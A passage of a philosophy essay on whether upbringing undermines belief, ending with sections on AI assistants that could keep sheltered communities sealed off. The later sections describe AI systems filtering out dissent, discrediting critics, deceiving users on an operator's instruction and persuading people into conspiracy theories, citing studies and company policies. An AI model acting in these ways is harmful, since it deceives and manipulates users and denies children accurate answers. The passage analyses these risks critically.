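Cohen's description fits Same Standards better. He thought that students at each school were especially impressed by the local arguments because these came with "the added persuasiveness of personal presentation" and personal relationships. Few philosophers at either school would say that an argument is better because a friend made it. So by Elga's test, Cohen should have become less confident.

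Real upbringings probably combine the two versions. A child may learn the standard that scripture outranks fossil evidence and also pick up the habit of going easy on a beloved pastor's weaker arguments.

### Whether the origin matters apart from disagreement

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, separates causes of a belief from grounds for it. Someone who says he believes Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen has given both. "Because I went to Oxford" gives only a cause. White thinks Cohen should be troubled simply by the fact that very smart, well-informed philosophers disagree with him, and that the origin of his belief draws attention to this disagreement but gives him no further reason for doubt.

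This fits part of the story, since Cohen began by noticing that Harvard philosophers disagreed. But suppose that Harvard's philosophy department had closed in 1950 and nobody now rejected the distinction. Cohen could still learn that students of philosophy believe whatever their teachers believe. It would be strange if he could be more confident because an accident had removed his critics. He similarly said that an imaginary twin should be as troubling as a real one.

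According to DiPaolo and Simpson (2016), in *Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief*, Andreas Mogensen, who shares White's general view, holds that even disagreement that doesn't exist can undermine a belief if its absence is arbitrary. This deals with the closed department, but only by raising a question about where beliefs come from. To judge whether the absence of critics is arbitrary, Cohen would have to ask why everyone around him believes what they do.

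People in a sheltered community may know of no serious critics of their beliefs because their parents chose the town and the school. If disagreement mattered only when people knew about it, the most sheltered would have the least reason to doubt.

Where beliefs come from also affects how much weight agreement deserves. If forty Oxford colleagues all learned the distinction from the same three teachers, their agreement adds little to the opinion of those three. So even if White is right that the worry really comes from disagreement, a person may need to know the origins of the beliefs to decide how seriously to take the disagreement.

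### When two answers are both rational

Schoenfield's *Permission to Believe* (2014) defends believers such as her religious friend Carmen, who was deeply troubled by the thought that she would have believed something else if she had grown up elsewhere. The defence depends on permissivism, the view that two people can respond differently to the same evidence and both be rational. Schoenfield gives the example of palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, although they have read much the same research. It seems harsh to call one side irrational. She also argues that if there were only one rational response to any evidence, there would have to be an exact number of black ravens that a person must see before concluding that all ravens are black. She finds it hard to believe that being rational could reveal such a number.

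She then asks why some origins are so clearly worrying. In one of her cases, a student solves a logic problem and then learns that the teacher tossed a coin and, if it landed tails, put a drug in the student's coffee that nearly always leads people to the wrong answer. Suppose the student would be right 95% of the time without the drug and 5% of the time with it. Before looking at the answer again, the chance that it is right is:

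0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 50%

The student should clearly become less confident. Schoenfield sees two possible explanations. The student has reason to fear either that the answer is *irrational* or that it is *false*. In a logic problem, a reason to fear one is also a reason to fear the other, but she thinks this need not hold where evidence permits more than one response.

Suppose a religious community and a secular one each teach their children rational standards, and the same evidence supports belief in God by one set of standards and disbelief by the other. A woman from the religious community would have formed a rational belief in either place, so she has no reason to fear that hers is irrational. She may still have reason to fear that it is false, since she would have believed the opposite elsewhere. But Schoenfield argues that if this were enough reason to give up the belief, the same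 evidence could never make two opposing answers rational, even where upbringing plays no part. Anyone who accepts permissivism, the view that it sometimes can, must therefore reject this reason for giving up the belief.

In the coin-tossing scholar's case, this gives the same results as Elga's test. If Oxford and Harvard teach different but rational standards, he may keep his view. If students at both schools fail to apply their own standards, he may have reasoned irrationally and should doubt his view. Vavova reports that Schoenfield thinks the real Cohen may have been in the second position.

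The defence depends on the large assumption that more than one answer to whether God exists is rational. Schoenfield acknowledges this assumption but does not argue for it. The defence would not cover many childhood beliefs. A reasonable person who knows the evidence that the Earth is billions of years old could not conclude that it is a few thousand years old, so permissivism does not help someone who was taught that in a church school. Nor does it help someone who was taught the Nazi doctrine that Jews caused their own persecution.

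Even where the defence applies, it is also unclear how much comfort it offers. *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* points out that philosophers who disagree usually want to know which view is true, not only whether both sides have reasoned correctly. Carmen likewise seems to want to know whether God exists, and it may not console her to hear that she would have been equally rational as an atheist.

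Schoenfield answers that Carmen can defend her belief in the usual way, with arguments and evidence. Part of having standards is thinking that they lead to the truth, so she will think her own more likely to do so than an atheist's, even though she considers both rational. In *Can Arbitrary Beliefs Be Rational?*, Skipper points out that if Carmen must regard her own standards as the better guide, and has no independent reason to think that her town was more likely to teach good ones, then she has to believe that she was lucky to learn them. Yet it seems irrational to believe this without evidence. Skipper argues that we must give up one of three ideas, though he does not say which: that such beliefs can be rational, that rational people trust their own standards most, or that they may not simply assume they were lucky.

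### Independent reasons to expect a mistake

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought people with good evidence for a belief could ignore where it came from, and count themselves lucky that their upbringing inclined them towards it. Vavova objects that facts about how a belief arose can be evidence of error. If someone learns that a hypnotist made them believe Portland is the capital of Maine, they should doubt it, even though the hypnosis has nothing to do with geography. Someone who discovers that their favourite biology textbook is badly out of date should likewise doubt what they learned from it.

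However, nearly every belief has some irrelevant influence behind it, so Vavova does not think finding one is always a reason for doubt. She proposes that people should become less confident to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are unreliable on the subject. "Independent" means that they must set aside the belief in question and the reasoning that led to it. The student in the drug case can't argue that the coffee must have been harmless because the answer is obviously right.

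Much depends on whether people need evidence that they are reliable or only have to respond to evidence that they are not. If they had to show independently that they were reliable before believing anything, they would believe almost nothing. Vavova requires only that they respond to evidence of unreliability, so someone who has no idea whether their upbringing was a good guide can keep the beliefs it gave them, unless they learn that it was a bad one.

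The coin toss alone therefore doesn't give the scholar enough reason to doubt his belief. Learning that Oxford students systematically overrate their teachers' arguments would give him a good independent reason. It is harder to say what follows if he learns only that the two schools turn out graduates with opposite views. In the invented example, he could work out that half the graduates were wrong without taking a side on the distinction, which looks like independent evidence that this kind of training is unreliable. A defender of Oxford could reply that this figure combines the two schools, and that Oxford's graduates might be right 90% of the time. To settle this, the scholar would need evidence about which school is better at philosophy that doesn't depend on agreeing with that school.

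Vavova accepts that her principle does not make particular cases easy to judge, but it does explain why they differ. A person from a religious town may know of no reason to doubt its teachers' judgment about religion, while someone who learns that those teachers lied about what critics say has a reason to doubt them on every subject where critics matter.

### Indoctrination

DiPaolo and Simpson think the other philosophers have missed what often makes the challenge sting. When an aunt tells a minister in the 1880s that he opposes votes for women only because of how he grew up, she means that other people trained him to hold his views, not just that he came to them by accident. In their example, the minister had once been drawn to feminist ideas, until his teachers at the seminary scolded him for it.

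They describe five practices that tend to produce inflexible belief:

- discouraging critical questions
- presenting belief as a matter of loyalty to the group
- teaching students to overrate people who agree and underrate people who don't
- attaching pride to belief and fear or shame to doubt
- repeating the doctrine far more often than teaching requires

An education need not include all of these practices, and can include them to varying degrees. Their clearest case is a child in a strict, closed religious community who is cut off from outside information. They count a graduate school full of like-minded scholars as a partial case. Black's family treated leaving as cowardice, which fits the second and fourth practices. A parent who sternly tells a toddler not to touch the stove is doing something different, because the toddler can't yet follow the reasons and the order doesn't stop her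 from learning to reason later.

In *The Origin of Belief*, DiPaolo and Simpson argue that people who discover they were indoctrinated should become less confident in what they were taught, because indoctrination mostly spreads falsehoods. They think even people who practise indoctrination must agree that it does. For example, Catholics who think some children are being indoctrinated into Catholicism will think those children are learning the truth, but that children indoctrinated into Islam or atheism are not.

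Suppose that ten communities each teach 100 children a creed that contradicts the other nine. At most one creed can be entirely true, so at least 900 of the 1,000 children have learned something false. A child who knows only that she is one of the 1,000 should think her creed has at most a 10% chance of being entirely true. DiPaolo and Simpson compare this to believing a headline and then finding out that it came from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. The reader should conclude that the headline is probably false rather than merely ignore it.

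The figure depends on the number of rivals and on which claims are in dispute. If there are only two possible answers and equal numbers of children learn each, half will be right, and indoctrination will be no worse than guessing. Oxford and Harvard are such a case, because the distinction is either sound or not. All ten creeds might also agree that stealing is wrong, and the calculation would then give no reason to doubt it. DiPaolo and Simpson accept that indoctrination might be merely unreliable, and say that people should then still lower their confidence, though not by as much.

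They also disagree with Elga about the general worry. Elga's scholar lacks an independent reason to think that he is reliable, whereas a person who discovers that they were indoctrinated has an independent reason to think that they are unreliable. That person can take that reason seriously without having to doubt everything else.

This seems the strongest case for doubting a belief because of its origins alone, and it best fits the most sheltered childhoods. But it only helps people who can recognise indoctrination, and indoctrination may make that difficult. DiPaolo and Simpson argue that telling indoctrinated people to check their own reasoning does little good, because they will think they already have. Research on the bias blind spot, in which people saw more bias in others than in themselves, supports this.

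### Standards that come from the upbringing

Anyone who checks their upbringing has to use some standard, and may have learned that standard from the same upbringing. A man taught as a boy to settle questions by reading scripture will find that scripture supports what his parents taught him. A woman whose parents were scientists will ask for experiments, and will find that experiments support her parents' way of thinking. If either tries to check the standard itself, they will need another one, whose origin they can question in the same way, and so on in a regress.

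Skipper describes an imaginary society whose citizens put no weight on what anyone tells them. Their slogan is "Think for yourself!" A citizen who wonders whether this is wise cannot learn from others that it isn't, because he would give their advice no weight.

Schoenfield and Elga both think that nobody can escape the regress. People cannot justify their most basic ways of weighing evidence without relying on them, whether they grew up in a cult or in a university town. Schoenfield concludes that it is unfair to demand independent justification from Carmen, because the same demand would lead to doubt about almost everything.

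That seems right about the most basic standards, but people rarely disagree at that level. The flat-Earther and the round-Earther both trust their eyes, and both expect a ship to arrive when a good navigator says it will, so they can test the shape of the Earth by standards they share. Most people also hold several standards, which can conflict. Black's white nationalist parents taught her to distrust critics, but they also taught her to justify her views with evidence, and she eventually relied on the second lesson to reject the first.

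The regress is therefore most serious for someone raised with a standard that protects the doctrine and nothing that could count against it. Members of the echo chambers Nguyen describes come close to this, because they judge every source by whether it agrees with them. Even then, people judge prices, weather and illness by ordinary standards, which they may one day apply to the doctrine.

### What a careful thinker can do

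Resisting one's teachers could remove the link between school and belief without bringing students any closer to the truth. If Oxford makes students too fond of the distinction, they could deliberately lower their confidence in it until they were no more likely to accept it than Harvard students. In the invented example, acceptance would settle at 50% in both schools. If the distinction is sound, 100 of the 200 students would then be right, exactly as many as before, and some students with good reasons would have given up a correct view.

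A better remedy is to immerse oneself in the other side's best arguments. Cohen did part of this when he worked through Quine's article, but he read it in Oxford, among Oxford friends, with mostly Oxford-style replies to draw on. Fuller immersion would have meant spending a year among people who found Quine convincing and could answer Cohen's objections as he raised them. Someone who has considered many opposing arguments and never changed their mind about anything has some reason to distrust how they read them.

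Immersion in opposing views can mislead too. Some people find that spending weeks with a long book they disagree with shifts their views even though none of its arguments convince them, and that the shift fades after they stop reading. This looks more like the effect of spending time with someone than like learning. It suggests that people should note which arguments changed their minds, and check whether those arguments still seem good a month after they stop reading the other side.

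People can also allow for arguments they have not heard yet. Suppose Cohen is 90% sure of the distinction, but expects that a year at Harvard would be equally likely to leave him 90% or 70% sure. On average he expects to end up at 80%, so he should be 80% sure already, because staying at 90% would ignore evidence he expects to find. A sheltered person who knows that intelligent outsiders disagree can make the same adjustment without knowing what the outsiders would say.

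Another test is whether one's reason for dismissing the other side would persuade someone who grew up on that side. *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions (2008)* says that Cohen's belief should be undermined at once if the Harvard philosophers' reasons are as weighty as Oxford's and each side is merely more familiar with its own. Deciding that the other side is less well informed is an easy way to avoid this conclusion. Because a Harvard student would be just as quick to say so about Oxford, the judgement needs support that both could recognise, such as a fact the other side has overlooked or a prediction that failed.

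DiPaolo and Simpson recommend investigating one's upbringing, because introspection will reveal little. A person can ask relatives and former teachers how they handled awkward questions, visit the old school, or compare notes with people who grew up in other places. Someone who has never lived away from the community can leave it for a time. The philosopher Allen Buchanan left a racist community at 18 and came to see that what he had learned there about race was false. His first reaction was "a bitter sense of betrayal" towards the parents, pastor and teachers he had trusted.

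Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, argues that learning about an irrelevant influence can give a person reason to look into a belief even when it does not justify giving the belief up. This suits many people from sheltered homes, who cannot tell at the outset whether their upbringing was a good guide. They don't have to decide that as soon as they learn where their beliefs came from, but they would need a reason not to look further. Someone like Black risks being shunned even for looking, a risk Cohen did not face, since nobody at Oxford would have stopped speaking to him for agreeing with Quine.

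## A scenario in which AI seals off a childhood

Buchanan could leave his community at 18 and learn that it had misled him. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris worries that such escapes may become rarer. In a 2025 essay, he imagines Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000 who still teach that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old, and whose AI systems block anything that might suggest otherwise.

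Shlegeris offers this as a possibility worth exploring, not a forecast. He assumes that the world has avoided worse outcomes, such as AI systems or a small group of people seizing power. In his scenario, everyone gets enough of the wealth from AI that nobody has to work. Governments don't force AI systems to show people other views, but they do limit how far communities can shut themselves off, so families have about as much freedom as American homeschoolers have now.

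### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Isolation leaks today because it takes constant work, it costs children opportunities, and each generation dies and gives way to one that has met other ideas.
2. AI could remove all three limits.
3. AI will also make the outside world more dangerous, so parents will have good reason to want isolation.
4. Most people will choose a belief that is central to their identity over the principle of believing whatever they would believe if they were better informed.

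Shlegeris concludes that some communities will seal themselves off and stay sealed for a very long time.

Parents who want to shield a child now have to check books, films and websites, find a suitable curriculum for every subject, and live close to enough like-minded families. An AI system could write thousands of novels that fit the family's values and are as gripping as bestsellers. It could teach advanced calculus without ever mentioning evolution, read all the child's messages, and warn the parents about signs of doubt. Shlegeris adds that small communities now depend partly on mainstream entertainment because few have enough talented writers and film-makers of their own, and AI would end that dependence too.

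Shared wealth would remove the second limit, since parents would no longer have to choose between protecting a child's faith and preparing the child to earn a living. But it would also make leaving easier. Former Haredi men often end up in low-skilled jobs, and a guaranteed income would spare them that work, though it would not prevent the loss of their families. Shlegeris considers only the effect on parents, so the second limit is a weaker part of his case than the first.

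Long life would remove the third. If medicine stops people from ageing, the church elders who set the rules in 2025 could still be enforcing them in 3025.

The third premise makes the parents in this scenario more sympathetic than the ones Humphrey criticised. Swindlers now study rich people closely because the reward justifies the effort. Once AI labour is cheap, Shlegeris argues, everyone will be worth targeting, and media companies will be far better at capturing attention. A parent who installs a strict filter may be right about the danger, but the filter could also block a good geology textbook.

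Shlegeris supports the fourth premise mainly with his view of human psychology. Many of his friends expect creationists to change their minds once they have good evidence and time to reflect. He thinks these friends wrongly assume that other people value truth as much as they do. He expects that if a highly capable AI system told a devout Christian that their faith was unfounded, the Christian would switch to a competitor that would say otherwise.

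The earlier cases suggest that much depends on who chooses what a person is exposed to. Pupils who had to take lessons on evolution often came to accept it, whereas few of the students in Beijing used free access to read foreign news until someone paid them to look. In Shlegeris's scenario, parents choose for their children, who later choose for themselves by the standards their parents taught them.

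### Whether anyone would stay sealed in

One commenter on the essay speculated that nobody will sell a chatbot that stops its owner from talking to an honest one. Most people would therefore meet an honest chatbot at some point, out of curiosity or by accident. If it cared about their welfare and thought they were in a bad situation, it would keep in touch and eventually talk them out of their false beliefs.

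A thousand years is a long time to avoid such a conversation. Suppose each member of a community has a 1 in 1,000 chance every year of having one that ends the belief. The share who still believe after 1,000 years is:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

To keep 90% of its members, the community would have to cut the yearly chance of losing each one to about 1 in 10,000. Long life therefore hurts the community as well as helping it, because each member has more time to meet a critic. But the risk may fall with age. Most Americans who switch religion do so by 30, so a person who still believed at 40 might remain at fairly low risk for centuries.

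Shlegeris replied that he saw no structural difference between an honest chatbot and a dishonest one trying to take people's money. It would be reasonable for a family to have its own AI system watch every conversation with an outside chatbot, but that system could block critics as well as frauds. It could also discredit critics in advance, as Begby described. A girl's parents can warn her about outsiders only in general terms, but an assistant could prepare a rebuttal to the particular person she was about to meet.

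### What the companies' rules allow

Another commenter objected that the leading AI companies already forbid such uses by requiring their models to be objective. A third thought OpenAI's rules would let community leaders control what members learn. The third commenter is closer to the truth about OpenAI.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) sets out rules for ChatGPT and the company's other models. It ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's own fixed rules first, then instructions from developers (the customers who build products on its models), and then those from users. By default, the models should answer factual questions from the best evidence and should not lie, but developers can override both defaults. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model argues against it to a user who may not know about the instruction.

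OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) confirms that users and developers can override truthfulness and objectivity if they do so explicitly. A company that makes a creationist tutor could meet that condition with one sentence in its instructions to the model.

OpenAI bans the use of its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy, and its usage policies prohibit some kinds of deception. A tutor that taught children the Earth is a few thousand years old would break these rules only if OpenAI classed the lessons as deception or manipulation, and the parents and the company might sincerely believe what it taught.

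OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT. It promises never to use its own system messages in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose, and it wants the model to resist outside customisation that would leave users unable to form informed opinions. For other products, OpenAI relies partly on competition, expecting that developers who restrict their users too much will lose them. That depends on users choosing the product, but a nine-year-old doesn't choose her tutor, and her parents may buy it precisely because of what it leaves out.

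OpenAI's newer rules on young people mostly concern other dangers. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe principles for users aged 13 to 17 that were added in December 2025. These cover topics such as self-harm and drugs, and encourage teenagers to involve parents or other trusted adults when there is a credible risk. Under an earlier addition, the models should not encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Neither addresses a teenager who has plenty of company but only among people who share one doctrine.

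Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives customers who build on them less freedom to mislead. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) calls these customers operators and distinguishes them from users by their role in the conversation. A father who wrote the instructions for a tutor and gave it to his daughter would therefore be the operator, and she would be the user.

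Operators may restrict what Claude discusses if there is plausibly a legitimate reason. An airline, for instance, can tell it not to talk about the weather. The father could probably have Claude teach biology without evolution. But operators may not instruct Claude to give users false information that could deceive them, so it should not sincerely tell the girl that the Earth is six thousand years old.

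Claude can also answer within a framework that is obvious from context. Askell and colleagues give the example of explaining what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works. By the same reasoning, Claude could explain what Genesis teaches about creation without bringing up geology, as long as the girl could ask directly whether it was true. If her father had ruled that question out, Claude should at least tell her that it can't help with it, so she can look elsewhere. She would then know that something was missing, but the students in Beijing knew that too, and most of them still didn't look for it.

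These rules also limit what an honest chatbot would do for someone from a sealed community. OpenAI lets its models explain that a theory has no evidence behind it but does not want them to try to persuade the user. Anthropic wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that small nudges could affect a whole society. A chatbot that followed either set of rules would answer a doubter's questions but would not try to deconvert anyone, as the first commenter had hoped it would.

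A community that runs its own model doesn't have to follow any company's rules. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, which people can download, run on their own machines and retrain. A church with some technical help could retrain one to express whatever beliefs the church wanted.

### Whether to forbid such assistants

The commenter who doubted that OpenAI's rules would prevent the scenario still expected governments and companies to write better ones. Shlegeris thinks they could, but that it would be illiberal, because AI companies would be deciding how much contact with the outside world their customers should have. He expects people to want assistants that respect their beliefs and companies to compete to sell them, so a government would have to ban such assistants. He points out that the United States already lets parents homeschool.

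His objection is much stronger for adults than for children. An adult who buys an assistant that never questions the Bible has made a choice, even if an upbringing shaped it, but a child given one has not. A government could leave adults alone and require only that any tutor sold for children answer accurately when a child sincerely asks a factual question. Parents could still teach their religion, as they could under White's approach in *Yoder*. Enforcing the rule against a model running on a family's own computer would be much harder, and might require the kind of surveillance that liberals object to.

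The computer scientist Wei Dai also fears that AI systems built to serve people's current values will lock believers into their present religion. He has proposed a different approach, which he calls half-baked, in which such systems would encourage good methods of reasoning instead of particular conclusions. He hopes people would then abandon false beliefs themselves. He distinguishes this from political indoctrination, which pushes opinions on questions such as how to distribute income.

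Dai's condition is that people first work out what good reasoning is, and he thinks this is very unlikely to happen before AI matches human abilities. In practice, he expects strong pressure towards indoctrination. A critic in the same discussion added that religious people have their own idea of good reasoning, which may put faith above argument and tradition above open-mindedness. This is the regress that troubled Schoenfield and Elga, since a programme for teaching better standards has to start from somebody's standards. Dai could still start with standards that nearly everyone shares, such as checking whether a prediction came true.

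### Assistants that compete for believers

Ozzie Gooen, who works on tools for forecasting and reasoning, has described how lock-in could happen among adults even when nothing blocks their access to other views. In his 2028 scenario, Trump supporters use one AI reasoning system, the far left another, and people in the middle a third. A fourth, used by academics and hedge funds, is the most accurate, but it is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to. Few people care about the tests that show its accuracy, and the Trump supporters' system has become very good at making its users distrust the fourth system.

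At first, the accurate system's backers win money by betting against the others. Their advantage then shrinks, because every system becomes good at practical short-term questions while keeping its own worldview. The systems compete for people who have not yet settled on one, since committed users are much harder to convert. Eventually most people defer to a single system for life.

Gooen labels this speculative fiction, and it isn't evidence about what will happen. But it raises a problem for the hope that people will one day apply their everyday standards to their doctrine. In his story, a person's assistant is right about prices, illness and the weather, which gives them good reason to trust it on everything else. A child who grew up with one would have seen it be right thousands of times before asking it about God or the age of the Earth.

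### Whether talking with AI changes entrenched beliefs

Both sides in the discussion assume that AI can change what people believe, and experiments support this. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published a study of 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words, then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had told to argue against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. It occurred even among people who said the belief was important to their identity.

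Most participants still leaned towards the theory afterwards, though about a quarter no longer did. People may also find it easier to give up a conspiracy theory they picked up as adults than one their parents, school and friends all taught them.

In follow-up work in 2025, Costello and his colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they stopped the model from using facts and evidence, and Esther Boissin and colleagues found that the conversations worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert. Believers seem to have responded to specific answers to their own reasons, which Black also got from the college friend who went through the evidence with her.

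A 2026 study by Costello and colleagues showed that the same method can spread false beliefs. They asked 2,724 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued for or against it. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and participants rated the version that argued for the theory more favourably. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and a later corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief.

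These last two results favour the optimists, because they suggest that truth has an advantage when a model has to be accurate and the person hears the other side. Neither condition holds in Shlegeris's scenario, since the community sets the model's instructions and its filter blocks corrective conversations. All the participants in these experiments had agreed to talk with an AI system for a study, and nobody was trying to stop them. The experiments therefore measure the effects of such conversations, but not how many people from a sealed community would ever start one.
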